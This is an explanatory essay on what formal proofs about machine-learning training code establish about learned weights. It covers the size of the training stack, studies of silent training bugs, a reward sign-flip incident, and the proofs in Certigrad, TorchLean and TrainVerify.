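# Formal verification of machine-learning training: what proofs about short code establish about learned weights

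## Training procedures, formal proofs and the argument from short code

Formal verification means proving mathematically that software meets a precise requirement. The aviation industry uses it on critical onboard software, and as machine learning has moved into cars and aircraft, researchers have asked whether the same methods could cover AI systems. Training code seems a promising target because it is short. A programmer can write the central algorithm of deep learning or reinforcement learning in a few hundred lines, far fewer than a web browser or a compiler needs. But this code produces a model whose outputs depend on its weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, set by training rather than written by a programmer. A proof about the code is therefore a proof about the program that produced the model, and it takes some care to work out what follows for the model itself.

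### What a training procedure does

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, and a training procedure is the algorithm that adjusts them. In ordinary programming, a person writes the instructions for a task. Cold Takes' *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”* explains to lay readers that machine learning is closer to searching over possible programs for one that performs well. The search needs data, a measure of performance and a method of improvement.

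In deep learning the measure is usually a loss, a number that grows as the model's outputs get further from the desired ones. The gradient of the loss contains one slope for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased. An update step moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, by its slope times a constant called the learning rate. Training repeats this step many times.

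One weight is enough to show the whole process. Let the model multiply its input x by a weight w, so that its output is w·x. Let the data consist of a single point, x = 1, with a label y, the output the model should give. Take half the squared error as the loss, ½(w − y)². Its slope is w − y. With a learning rate of 0.5, each update replaces w with w − 0.5(w − y), which is the average of w and y. Start at w = 0 and set y = 1, and the weight goes to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. Each step halves the remaining distance, so for any label y the weight after t steps is

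y(1 − 2^−t).

Real training differs from this in scale, and also in using chance. The program typically draws the starting weights at random and picks a random batch of examples for each step. A compact way to write all this is

w = A(D, r),

where A is the algorithm, D the data, r the random choices and w the final weights. Fixed settings such as the learning rate and the number of steps belong to A. So does the starting weight if the programmer fixed it, as with the 0 above; if the program drew it at random, it belongs to r.

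Reinforcement learning fits the same notation with some adjustment. It trains a policy, a rule (usually a network) that chooses an action in each situation. The policy acts, the environment returns a new situation and a reward, and the update makes actions that earned reward more likely. Suppose a policy with one weight presses either a left or a right button, each with probability one half at the start, and only the left button pays a reward of 1. In a standard form of the update with a learning rate of 1, a press on the left moves the weight from 0 to 0.5 and raises the probability of pressing left to about 62 percent. A press on the right earns nothing and leaves the weight at 0. The weights differ after one step even though the code and the environment are identical, so the formula has to include r. D has to stand for the environment and the rule that assigns rewards, rather than a fixed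 set of examples, because the policy's own actions partly determine which situations it meets.

### What a formal proof of a program consists of

A formal proof begins with a specification, a mathematical statement of what the program must do. For the one-weight trainer, a reasonable specification is that, for every real-valued label y and every whole number t, the weight after t steps equals y(1 − 2^−t). Testing the program on a few hundred labels would check the formula only for those labels, whereas a proof covers every label. At t = 0 the formula gives 0, which is the starting weight. If the formula holds after t steps, the next update averages y(1 − 2^−t) with y, giving y(1 − 2^−(t+1)), so the formula also holds after t + 1 steps. By induction, it holds for every t.

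A formal proof is written in a logic exact enough for a machine to check every step. The software that does this is called a proof assistant, and well-known ones include Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle. A person or another program may write the proof, and the author's skill or care hardly matters because the software checks the result. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) attributes the strength of proof assistants to their expressive logic and the small trusted core that does this checking. Its example of a strong result is CompCert, a C compiler whose developers used Coq to prove that the compiled program is equivalent to the source program, provided the source is free of what C calls undefined behaviour. This is a proof of functional correctness, which means that a program computes exactly what its specification requires.

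The proviso about undefined behaviour matters because every proof rests on a trusted base, which is everything it assumes to be correct without proof. This includes the axioms, the checker and the hardware, and often the compiler and the libraries. Urban and Miné warn that a tool may be sound only for an idealised version of the program, such as one that computes with real numbers where the machine uses floating-point numbers of limited precision. In the one-weight trainer with y = 1, for example, the weight approaches 1 in exact arithmetic but never reaches it. In standard 64-bit floating point it equals exactly 1 after 54 steps, because the machine has no number between 1 − 2^−53 and 1 and rounds up. A proof that the weight is always below the label is therefore correct for exact arithmetic but doesn't hold for the running program. The difference is harmless here, but it is harder to be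 sure of that in a computation with billions of roundings.

Aviation shows how engineers shrink a trusted base. Under the certification standard DO-178C, verification of source code counts for the binary that flies only if the compilation is certified too. Developers therefore chain tools together so that each one proves something another assumes, as Urban and Miné describe. Frama-C proves contracts for individual C functions, assuming that no pointer is invalid and no arithmetic overflows. Astrée, an automatic analyser, examines the entire program to rule those errors out. CompCert then carries the results from source to binary.

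By Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory, no tool can correctly decide for every program whether it meets a given non-trivial requirement on its behaviour. A verification tool must therefore give up full automation, coverage of all programs, or the guarantee of an answer every time. In practice this is less of an obstacle than it sounds, since engineers only need proofs about the programs they write.

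### The argument from short code

Put these pieces together and an attractive argument appears. It has four premises:

1. The code of a training procedure is short.
2. Short code is cheap to verify.
3. Correct training can be stated formally.
4. The behaviour people care about follows from correct training.

If all four hold, anyone who wants assurance about a model's behaviour can get it at modest cost by proving the training code correct.

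The argument rarely appears whole, because its premises come from different sources and people who accept one often reject another. The first premise is the most widely shared. Its defenders point out that, in suitably abstract mathematics, a few lines of pseudocode specify everything in a deep learning algorithm. *Glass box learners want to be black box*, a LessWrong post that is pessimistic about understanding the result, allows that a fairly short algorithm for intelligence may exist, but adds that the algorithm learns and modifies itself until "eventually it looks like noise". On that account, training turns a simple network into the highly complicated large language model that is deployed.

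Premise two generalises from ordinary experience, since a proof of a program has to account for every part of it. But the effort depends on more than length. Astrée can analyse programs of a few million lines automatically, with very few false alarms, because it checks only for a fixed class of run-time errors. CompCert required what Urban and Miné call a massive proof effort because the claim was full functional correctness. A short program with a demanding specification can easily take more effort to verify than a long one with a modest specification.

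The best-known defence of something like premise three comes from a late 2013 exchange on LessWrong, in the comments on Luke Muehlhauser's post *The Inefficiency of Theoretical Discovery*. The commenters were mainly arguing about whether certain theorems of logic stand in the way of safe self-modifying AI. Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student with experience of both AI and verification, had remarked that people routinely prove facts about programs although the general problem is undecidable. Another participant replied that, for safety, one would want to prove something like the claim that a program given a world state of type X and inputs of type Y always produces outputs of type Z. For many popular AI architectures, the participant wrote, nobody had "the foggiest idea" how to prove this.

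Steinhardt called that "flat-out false". He answered that program analysis can in principle prove the statement if someone can express X, Y and Z as formal conditions in the program's own language. He attributed the lack of tools mainly to a lack of demand, since most code does not look like machine learning code. He also conceded a technical difficulty, because the guarantees people want from learning systems are often statistical, and good techniques for verifying statistical properties did not yet exist.

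His opponent then asked how anyone could prove how a neural network would behave without running it. Steinhardt replied by sorting possible theorems by whether they could be proved. He ruled out a proof that the network will classify the next image correctly, because that might not be true. He considered it entirely possible to prove that the program's behaviour always stays within some well-defined regime. Between these he put properties that no existing tool he knew of could prove, though he expected that one could be built. These included the properties that the error on the training data falls at every step, and that the error on new data stays within a bound if the new data come from the same distribution as the training data.

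This defends premise three only if somebody can write down X, Y and Z, which is a large condition, and it does not commit Steinhardt to premise four. Whether anyone can meet that condition is still disputed in the debate over provably safe AI. One talk, *Provably Safe AI*, proposes verifying code that AI systems write and deploying that code instead of the networks themselves. Another, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that a formal model of the world only moves the problem.

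His examples also show that "correct training" is ambiguous. It can mean that the code performs the intended update, that the updates reduce the loss, or that the resulting model does well on new data. The one-weight trainer shows that the first can hold without the second. With a learning rate of 2.5 instead of 0.5, and y = 1, the weight goes from 0 to 2.5 and then to −1.25, moving further from the label each time. The program still performs its update exactly as specified, so a proof of functional correctness would succeed even though the training would be useless.

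Premise four is the oldest, because verification has always assumed it. As Khlaaf and Ryan explain in their guidance for autonomous vehicles in *Verification of the learned model*, traditional formal methods assume that one can infer what software does by analysing its source code. This assumption is sound for conventional programs. For example, a braking controller's source code, together with the meaning of the programming language, determines how the controller will respond to any sensor reading. Khlaaf and Ryan reject the assumption for machine learning systems: "their design determines how they learn, but not what they will learn". They take this point from a 2003 NASA publication. In the notation above, the source code fixes A, but the behaviour depends on w, which nobody can compute from A without D and r.

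### Five kinds of claim

Much of the disagreement comes from using "proved correct" for theorems about different objects. The phrase covers at least five kinds of claim. In the table, P stands for the property to be proved, and a subscript 0 marks a particular set of weights, data or random choices.

| Kind of claim | Form | In the one-weight example |
|---|---|---|
| About the program | The code computes A | Each pass through the loop replaces w with w − 0.5(w − y) |
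| For all data | For every D, A(D, r) has property P | For every y, the weight after t steps misses y by 2^−t times the size of y |
| For all weights | For every w, the system has property P | For every w, the output at x = 0 is 0 |
| About these weights | w₀ has property P | With w₀ = 0.875, outputs lie between −0.875 and 0.875 for every x from −1 to 1 |
| About this run | w₀ = A(D₀, r₀) | The weight 0.875 came from three steps with y = 1 |

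Certigrad, a training system with a machine-checked proof that it computes the correct gradients, belongs in the first row. The proof Steinhardt hopes for, that training error always falls, belongs in the second row and would need a condition on the learning rate.

A guarantee for all weights covers any particular weights, but few interesting properties hold for all weights. For the one-weight model, the output at x = 0 is about all one can state without knowing w. A guarantee for all data is a theorem about the function A. To apply it to a particular file of weights, the owner also needs a claim about the program, that the code computes A, and a claim about the run, that the code produced the file. The file alone cannot establish how it was produced, since a weight of 0.875 can result from three steps with the label 1 or one step with the label 1.75.

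Premise four requires a step from correct code, in the first row of the table, to well-behaved weights, in the fourth. In the example, the code alone implies that the weight after three steps is 0.875 times y. To conclude that outputs stay between −0.875 and 0.875 for inputs from −1 to 1, one must also know that y lies between −1 and 1, which is a fact about the data.

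## How much code a training run depends on

Training code can mean a dozen lines of pseudocode in a paper, a small program that runs on a laptop, or the training stack. The stack is all the software and hardware a run depends on, including the model code, libraries, compilers, drivers and chips. The first premise of the argument from short code is true of the pseudocode and the small program, but not of the stack, which is thousands of times longer and computes the weights of every large model in use.

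### What pseudocode leaves open

Pseudocode is short partly because it omits choices that affect the result. A well-studied example is PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning method that OpenAI published in 2017 and that later became a common way to fine-tune language models. For each action the policy took, let ρ be the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Let a be the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action turned out than the policy's average. PPO adjusts the weights to increase

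min(ρ·a, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·a),

where clip forces ρ into the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, and ε is often 0.2. Once a good action has become 20 percent more likely, the formula gives no credit for raising its probability further. This clipping was the published difference between PPO and an older method, TRPO, which limits each change to the policy with a more expensive constraint.

*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) lists nine choices that a standard PPO implementation makes in addition to clipping, including rescaling the rewards, normalising the observations, using a particular initialisation for the layers and lowering the learning rate during training. On simulated robot-control tasks, these choices accounted for most of PPO's advantage over TRPO. A version that kept them but dropped the clipping earned about as much reward as full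 PPO. The tasks were small by today's standards, and the proportions may well differ for language models. Either way, many programs satisfy the published formula, and some of them learn much better than others. If a specification leaves the choices open, the resulting theorem covers good and bad variants alike, but listing every choice brings the specification closer to the length of the program.

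Even for a sum, pseudocode rarely specifies the order of the additions, which can change a floating-point result. *TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025), a project on checking distributed training, gives the example of adding 10^16, −10^16 and 1. Adding the two large numbers first gives 1, but adding −10^16 and 1 first gives 0 because the 1 is lost to rounding.

### From two hundred lines to millions

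A complete program settles these questions, and it can still be very short. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy describes his program *microgpt* as 200 lines of Python with no dependencies. It trains a small relative of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on a list of names and then generates new ones. The model has 4,192 weights and trains for 1,000 steps. The source file includes its own automatic differentiation, which computes the gradients, in fewer than forty lines. Each arithmetic operation records its inputs and local slopes, and a backward pass multiplies and adds those slopes according to the chain rule.

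It would be hard to find a better target for a proof than this program, but someone would still have to decide what counts as correct. The network uses a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Its graph has a corner at zero, so it has no slope there. The program uses a slope of 0 at that point. This is a common convention, but it doesn't follow from calculus, so the specification has to state it explicitly.

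According to a comment at the top of the file, it is the complete algorithm and "everything else is just efficiency". That is a fair description of the mathematics, but nearly all the code in a real training run is there for efficiency, and that code needs new arguments for correctness. One commenter on the file replaced the automatic differentiation with hand-derived gradients and reported a speedup of about 250 times. A proof about the original forty lines would not cover the new gradients, which the commenter tested numerically instead.

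Karpathy's nanochat is closer to a working system. It covers everything from preparing text to serving a chatbot, and trains its smallest model in about four hours on eight rented GPUs for roughly $100 (Karpathy, 2025, *nanochat*). The 2025 version had 8,304 lines in 44 files. Most of it is Python that calls PyTorch, the widely used deep learning library (Willison, 2025, *nanochat*), so the count leaves out the code that does most of the computing.

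Published line counts for PyTorch vary with the version and with what they include. *MoCo* (2024), a paper on testing deep learning libraries, counts the source lines of version 2.0.0. *Source lines of code*, a note from the rival library OpenNN, covers the native part of version 2.12.0. OpenNN's developers have an interest in making PyTorch look large, but the note lists the directories and the counting tool, so anyone can repeat the count. An undated code analysis, *pytorch / pytorch*, counts the main code in all languages.

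| Software | Lines | What the count covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| microgpt | 200 | The whole program | Karpathy |
| nanochat (2025) | 8,304 | Training, evaluation and chat interface, without libraries | *nanochat* |
| PyTorch 2.0.0 | 707,635 | C, C++ and Python source | *MoCo* |
| PyTorch 2.12.0 | 920,576 | C, C++ and GPU code, without the Python front end, tests or third-party code | OpenNN |
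| PyTorch, version unknown | 1,190,840 | Main code, with another 476,501 lines of tests | *pytorch / pytorch* |

PyTorch is not unusually large for its kind. Open Hub's *languages summary* puts TensorFlow, Google's library, at about 4.4 million lines of code.

Large runs add a distributed framework such as NVIDIA's Megatron-LM, which splits a model across many GPUs and combines the partial results. PyTorch itself depends on GPU libraries, compilers and drivers. NVIDIA distributes two of the most important libraries, cuBLAS and cuDNN, largely as compiled binaries, so outsiders can neither count their lines nor verify their source. Lu and colleagues estimate that the whole stack contains millions of lines of Python, C and CUDA, NVIDIA's language for GPU programs. They consider it impractical to verify training from end to end, and TrainVerify checks only the plan for dividing the model among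 devices.

In defense of the first premise, any one run surely executes a small part of PyTorch, so the library's line count overestimates how much code a proof would have to cover. But a verifier would also have to establish which part runs, and that depends on the model, the settings, the hardware and even the length of the input.

### Where training goes wrong

Most of this code matters to assurance because faults in it are not rare and do not always cause a crash. A silent error is a fault that makes training compute the wrong thing without a crash or a warning, and several studies have found such errors to be common. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects some of the earlier figures. Chen and colleagues (2023) examined 1,000 fixed bugs in four deep learning frameworks and found that 24.3 percent produced incorrect results without crashing. Zhang and colleagues (2020) sampled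 400 program failures on a Microsoft platform. Failures during model evaluation made up 24 percent of the sample but used 81 percent of its GPU time, because they appeared only after the training had run.

Faults also cross the boundaries between components. Huang and colleagues (2023) studied dependency bugs and found that half surfaced in a different dependency from the one that introduced them. Verifying the stack one component at a time can miss such faults, because two components can each meet their own specification even when those specifications conflict about what passes between them. *An Empirical Study of Issues in Large Language Model Training Systems* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) analysed 300 issues in DeepSpeed, Megatron-LM and Hugging Face's Transformers. Misuse of programming interfaces caused 19.67 percent of them and configuration errors 18.33 percent. Because settings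 are part of A, a run with a wrong setting can be a correct execution of the wrong algorithm.

Lu and colleagues found 26 bugs specific to distributed training in Megatron-LM, 28 in DeepSpeed and 25 in nnScaler. The most common cause was that the framework split a tensor (an array of numbers) or an operation incorrectly. One Megatron-LM bug scaled the loss by the wrong factor when several GPUs shared a long input. People trained many models with this bug during the more than eight months it went unnoticed, and diagnosing it took more than ten days of combined effort.

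The most detailed recent evidence comes from Plumbline, which Wen and colleagues built at Amazon to test training software before a long run. Between September and October 2026, they applied it to 13 combinations of three training frameworks and five newly released open models. They found 61 problems, 32 of them silent.

Plumbline compares each part of a run with a reference that the code under test did not produce. Where only one answer is correct, it requires an exact match. For example, it compares the tokens (the units of text a model reads) and labels of every training conversation with those that the model's official template produces. Before loading a model, it fills every weight with an invalid value, so any weight the loader skips is obvious. It then trains for one step with a learning rate of 0 and exports the result, which must equal the original model bit for bit.

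Gradients need more tolerance, because rounding makes two correct programs disagree slightly. Plumbline runs one training step in the framework and again in an independent implementation on an ordinary processor. For each group of weights it computes

s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖,

the size of the difference between the two gradients relative to the reference. The check fails if s exceeds four times the measured noise. In the runs that Wen and colleagues examined, steps without a known defect reached at most 3.44 times the noise, and those that failed because of a known defect started at 4.35 times. The threshold separates these cases, though not by much, and a fault with a smaller effect would pass.

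The problems fell into seven patterns.

| What went wrong | Problems | Silent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens or loss mask differed from the release | 12 | 11 | GLM-5.3-Flash got no training on the token that ends a reply |
| Layers broke under parallelism, packing or other GPU code | 14 | 6 | Some weights of DeepSeek-V4-Flash received eight times their gradient |
| Failures depended on sequence length | 9 | 1 | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next ran out of memory at step 2 |
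| Optimiser updates went missing or went wrong | 7 | 4 | 92 percent of sampled weights that should have changed did not |
| Resumed state differed from the saved state | 5 | 5 | The optimiser for GLM-5.3-Flash lost its step count |
| Conversion altered the model | 10 | 5 | gpt-oss-20b loaded with matrices in 32 experts transposed |
| Jobs on several machines hung or failed to launch | 4 | 0 | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next never finished its first step |

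At least 16 of the silent problems occurred in runs that looked healthy because they followed their recipe and trained stably to the end. The gpt-oss-20b case shows how this can happen. The loading code swapped rows and columns in one matrix of each "expert" (one of the model's parallel sub-networks). The matrices were square, so their dimensions still matched. The loss began at 17.08 instead of 1.48, worse than the 12.2 or so that would result from guessing uniformly among the model's roughly 200,000 possible tokens. It then fell, as a loss usually does when training starts from bad weights. Even the proof Steinhardt hoped for, that training error always falls, would not have exposed this fault.

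Of the 61 causes, 27 were in software that the framework depended on, not its own code. That supports counting the whole stack, although the figures are not failure rates for training in general. Wen and colleagues chose newly released models with unusual designs, whose supporting code was also new, and counted each pairing of a cause and a framework as one problem. Their gradient check covers only a single step through a model's first layers, and it produces no result where no independent implementation exists, as with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Comparing a framework with the reference also misses bugs in any code they share. A human reviewer confirms each problem, and nobody outside Amazon appears to have repeated the study.

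### The reward with the wrong sign

A well-known incident at OpenAI involved much less code. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue text in ways people preferred. Human labellers compared continuations, a second network learned to predict their choices, and its prediction served as the reward. A penalty limited how far the model drifted from ordinary language.

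During the project, a change meant only to reorganise the code flipped the sign of the reward. This would ordinarily have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the model kept writing fluent text. Training now favoured the continuations that people would rate lowest. The researchers had told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model quickly learned to produce nothing else. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem after it had finished.

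The fault was a minus sign in the code that defines the training objective. The gradient code and the optimiser could both be correct in such a run, and a proof about either would still hold, even though they would be minimising what the researchers wanted to maximise.

### Which faults a proof could catch

Gradient code is the best case for verification because calculus defines what the code should compute, and Certigrad shows that its correctness can be proved. In the DeepSeek-V4-Flash fault, the framework summed a gradient across eight GPUs a second time. The specification there would be that the distributed computation equals the computation on one device. Tools such as TrainVerify and Scalify aim to verify this kind of equivalence.

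The lost updates in Plumbline's table are harder to catch. The framework stored weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, and used a learning rate of 0.000005. For a weight near 0.02, the nearest other values the format can represent are about 0.00012 away. The optimiser typically moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, so the new value rounds back to the old one. An update would have to be about twelve times larger to change the stored weight. A proof over real numbers would miss this fault. Catching it requires a specification of the rounding, such as an upper bound on how far the stored weight may lie from the exact one.

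Data formatting also has a usable specification. The training pipeline must turn every conversation into the same tokens as the model's official template does. A proof that the two programs agree could cover all possible conversations, but for a fixed data set it has little advantage over Plumbline's method of comparing every row. Both methods rely on the official template being correct, because the specification is defined in terms of it.

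A loss mask determines which tokens the model learns from, and here more depends on the wording of the requirement. If the specification for GLM-5.3-Flash had required only that training cover the text of each reply, a mask that omits the end marker would satisfy it and the proof would succeed, so the specification has to mention the marker. A similar problem could arise in microgpt, which truncates any document longer than 15 characters and so drops its end marker. According to a comment in the file, the longest name in the data has exactly 15 characters, so the program is correct for those names but would fail silently on longer ones. A useful theorem would need to state that limit as a condition on the data.

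The obvious specification for checkpoint conversion, which translates weights between file formats, is that loading a model and exporting it again returns the original. This catches dropped or misnamed weights, but it can miss a transposed matrix, because an export routine with the matching error would transpose it back. A stronger specification requires the loaded model to compute the same outputs as the released one for every input, up to a bound on rounding. This rules out the gpt-oss-20b error but needs a formal definition of what the released model computes.

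The sign error was easy to specify against, even though reward code looks like the worst candidate for proof because it encodes what people want. One sufficient requirement is that, when the penalty is equal, a continuation with a higher predicted human preference receives a higher reward. Another is that the reorganised code computes the same reward as the old code, which can be stated without defining good text. Requiring a proof of either would have stopped the change before the run. Neither proof would show that the learned preferences were the right ones, and code that met the second requirement would keep any mistake in the old version.

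Hardware is part of the trusted base, so a proof about software cannot rule out hardware faults. Engineers can verify a chip's design, but a manufacturing defect or a randomly flipped bit affects a single device, not the design. If two devices perform each step and the program continues only when their results agree, one can prove that a fault in one device never reaches the weights, assuming the two do not fail in the same way at the same time. Performing each step twice doubles the run's computation.

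## Proving that a program computes the intended training step

Researchers have proved that programs compute the gradients that calculus defines, and that distributed programs compute the same function as their single-device versions. Nearly all of these proofs assume that the machine's numbers are exact.

### Certigrad and the gradient

*Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (Selsam, Liang and Dill, 2017) uses softplus, log(1 + e^x), a smooth relative of ReLU, to show how a proof exposes a bug. Suppose a programmer writes the gradient of softplus as 1/(1 + e^x) instead of e^x/(1 + e^x). Both formulas give 0.5 at x = 0, so a test there passes. At x = 2, the wrong formula gives 0.12 and the correct one gives 0.88.

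In the proof assistant Lean, the programmer states the requirement that, for every x, the function equals the derivative of softplus. A proof command then applies the rules of differentiation and reduces the claim to

1/(1 + e^x) = e^x/(1 + e^x).

Nobody can prove this for every x, because it holds only at 0. But the right-hand side is the correct gradient, so the failed proof also shows how to fix the code. Once the programmer makes that change, the same proof script succeeds. Any sensible set of tests would have caught this bug. The method is more useful where a correct answer is hard to recognise, such as for gradients that involve random sampling.

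Certigrad, the system that Selsam and colleagues built in Lean, handles such gradients. Its users describe a model as a graph of operations, some of which draw random numbers. The loss is the average, over all possible draws, of the sum of the graph's final values. Computing that average exactly is usually impractical, so the program makes one set of draws and computes a gradient from it. For a single parameter θ, the main theorem is

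E[bprop(g, θ, X)] = ∇E[cost(g, X)],

where g is the graph, X the values that the draws produced, cost the sum of the final values, bprop the gradient program, E the average over draws and ∇ the slope with respect to θ. In other words, the sampled gradients are unbiased: their average is the true gradient of the average loss.

Testing is awkward here because a correct program may never return the correct gradient on any single run. Suppose the graph adds noise to θ, either +1 or −1 with equal probability, and squares the result. The average cost is θ² + 1, and its gradient is 2θ, which is 6 when θ = 3. The program computes twice the noisy value, so it returns either 8 or 4. A statistical test could check the average over many runs, but a slightly biased program could pass if the threshold were loose.

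The theorem assumes that every node in the graph has a unique identifier and that every final value is a single number. Certain nodes must be differentiable for all possible random draws. The averages in the theorem must exist, and differentiating before averaging must give the same result as averaging first, because the program differentiates within each sample while the specification differentiates the average. Selsam and colleagues discovered some of these conditions only when they could not complete the proof without them. Applying the guarantee to a particular model also requires a proof that the model meets the conditions, and Certigrad includes a program that tries to prove this automatically.

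Selsam and colleagues built the proof in two stages. They first wrote the simplest program that could satisfy the specification, which handles one parameter at a time and stores no intermediate results. They started from a placeholder that always returned zero and used the goals they could not prove to work out what each branch had to return. Then they wrote a faster version, which handles all parameters together and reuses stored results, and proved it equivalent to the simple one. Although they describe the code for storing results as simple and short, the proof exposed two errors in it, one conceptual and one syntactic.

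To test whether Certigrad was usable, its developers trained a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input, on the MNIST handwritten digits in both Certigrad and TensorFlow. The loss fell at the same rate in both systems, and Certigrad took 7 percent longer per epoch, or pass through the data. The proof adds no run time because Lean checks it once beforehand. The comparison used two CPU cores, so it does not show how Certigrad would compare with a library tuned for GPUs.

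### What Certigrad assumes

Most of Certigrad's speed comes from Eigen, a C++ library for matrix operations. The proof is about matrix operations as Lean defines them, so it applies to the running program only if Eigen computes the same functions. Certigrad also assumes that its procedure for drawing samples from each basic distribution, such as the Gaussian, matches the formula for that distribution. The main theorem covers the gradient but not ADAM, the rule that turned gradients into weight changes in the MNIST run.

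The proof treats every number as a real number with unlimited precision, whereas the running program uses floating-point numbers. Selsam and colleagues acknowledge that this substitution technically invalidates the specification, but they regard rounding as a separate, well-understood source of error that further proofs could address.

Axioms are the riskiest part of the trusted base. Selsam and colleagues did not construct integrals or real numbers from first principles. They assumed the standard properties, which saved a great deal of work, but a single false assumption can make every later proof worthless. Their illustration is the axiom that x/x = 1 for every x, which omits the condition that x is not 0. It allows this derivation:

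0 = 0 · 1 = 0 · (0/0) = (0 · 0)/0 = 0/0 = 1.

If 0 equals 1, then for any number a, a = a · 1 = a · 0 = 0. All numbers are then equal, so the wrong softplus gradient is provably correct. The proof checker would accept this proof because each step follows from the axioms.

Certigrad never relied on that axiom, but its first draft used unsound ones. Selsam and colleagues deliberately left out the conditions under which integrals exist, to simplify the early work. They considered a well-meaning developer extremely unlikely to exploit such a gap by accident. When they later repaired the axioms, they had to add two preconditions to the theorem but did not have to change the program, which supports their view. Their argument is weaker when software searches for the proof, because an automated search will accept any proof of the goal, including one that relies on a contradiction in the axioms.

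### TorchLean and a shared definition of the model

Engineers often train a model in PyTorch, export it to another format and verify the exported copy. If the exporter handles padding or an attention mask differently, the proof applies to a different model from the one people run. In *TORCHLEAN*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this mismatch with a system that looks much like PyTorch but runs inside the proof assistant Lean 4. TorchLean turns a model into a graph of basic operations, each with a mathematical definition, and uses the same graph to run the model, compute gradients and prove properties. It can evaluate the graph with exact real numbers, 32-bit floating-point numbers, or intervals that bound each value from above and below.

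TorchLean's main theorem about training concerns gradients. For a graph G over the real numbers,

backprop(G, x, s) = (DG(x))ᵀ s.

Here x contains all the inputs, including the weights. DG(x) is the matrix of slopes of every output with respect to every input, ᵀ swaps its rows and columns, and s gives the importance of each output. A loss is a single output, so s is 1 and the result is the ordinary gradient.

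George and colleagues prove the slopes correct for each basic operation separately, then prove once that the method of combining them works for any graph. When several later operations use the same value, as happens in every transformer layer, the program must add up the slopes that come back from all of them, and this is easy to get wrong. For y = x² + 3x at x = 2, the squared term contributes a slope of 4 and the other term a slope of 3, so the gradient is 7. A program that overwrites the stored slope instead of adding to it returns 3 or 4, depending on which term it processes last.

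The theorem covers much more of modern deep learning than Certigrad did, including convolutions, softmax, layer normalisation, the common losses and attention without a mask. But George and colleagues list full GPT-style networks and masked decoder blocks as not covered, and most language models are built from those blocks. The theorem applies to dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, only once the random choice is fixed. It applies to ReLU only where the input is not exactly 0. At 0 the program follows a fixed convention, as microgpt does, and TorchLean does not claim that the result is a derivative.

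TorchLean also includes optimisers such as ADAM and complete training loops, but the paper's summary of verified results contains no theorem about an optimiser or a whole training run. Lean's type system provides some protection by making an array's dimensions part of its type, so a program that pairs a weight matrix with a gradient of a different shape will not compile. This check would have missed the transposed matrices in gpt-oss-20b because they were square.

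Many of its other results concern finished networks. In one example, a Lean checker examined a small handwritten-digit classifier on 360 test images. The classifier classified 349 correctly, and for 318 the checker confirmed that no change of up to 0.02 in each input value could alter the answer. This guarantee is about one set of weights and would hold however they were produced.

TorchLean contains a bit-level definition of 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, including rounding, infinities and the special value for invalid results. It also has a simpler model in which each operation computes the exact answer and then rounds it, which makes error bounds easier to prove. TorchLean includes a proof that the two agree for the core arithmetic operations, provided that no result overflows or is invalid. It remains an assumption that a particular GPU follows the bit-level definition.

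Running a program under that definition is extremely slow. Refining a small neural controller took about 1,212 seconds in TorchLean and about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch, a factor of roughly 80,000. TorchLean can use fast GPU code instead, but that code's agreement with the definitions is then tested or assumed rather than proved. George and colleagues acknowledge this and do not aim to compete with PyTorch on speed.

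### One computation on many devices

A correct gradient program can still produce wrong weights if the devices combine their results incorrectly. For example, two devices can split the work of computing the dot product [1 2] · [3 4] = 1·3 + 2·4 = 11. One multiplies 1 by 3 and gets 3, and the other multiplies 2 by 4 and gets 8. They must then add their results, an operation called all-reduce, so that both continue with 11. If the programmer leaves out the all-reduce, one device continues with 3 and the other with 8. Each result is still a single number, so the next operation accepts it and the program doesn't crash.

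Equivalence checking compares the single-device and multi-device versions of a program using symbols instead of numbers. This avoids two problems with running both versions and comparing their outputs. A second full-scale run on one device is impossible for the largest models, and the comparison would need a tolerance for rounding, as Plumbline's does. The single device computes a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, while the faulty version leaves a₁b₁ on one of the devices. A solver can find values for which these expressions disagree.

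TrainVerify does this for the plan that divides a model among devices. Lu and colleagues built it into nnScaler, a framework that generates such plans automatically. TrainVerify uses the single-device version of the model as the specification and extends both the single-device and multi-device versions to a full training step, including the backward pass and the optimiser update. It then replaces each number with a symbol and uses Z3, an automatic solver, to check whether the two versions agree for all inputs. To determine which values should be equal, it needs a record of how each array on each device relates to the original. In the vector example, the record would state that the two partial results add up to the original result.

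A symbolic expression for an entire language model would be far too large for any solver, so TrainVerify splits the model into stages. For each stage, it assumes that the inputs of the two versions match and proves that the outputs match. The outputs of one stage are the inputs of the next, so if every stage passes, the two versions of the whole step are equivalent.

The arrays are also too large to check directly, with thousands of rows and columns, so TrainVerify checks smaller ones. Every entry of a matrix product follows the same formula, so a proof about a small matrix can also cover a large one. The smaller arrays must still keep enough of the structure. If the two vectors in the example shrank to length 1, there would be nothing to add, and the missing all-reduce would go unnoticed. TrainVerify therefore never reduces that dimension below 2. Lu and colleagues give a mathematical argument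 that agreement on the reduced arrays implies agreement on the full ones. The argument relies on most operations in a language model applying one formula throughout and reading their inputs in a regular pattern. Exceptions, such as looking up a token in a table, need separate treatment.

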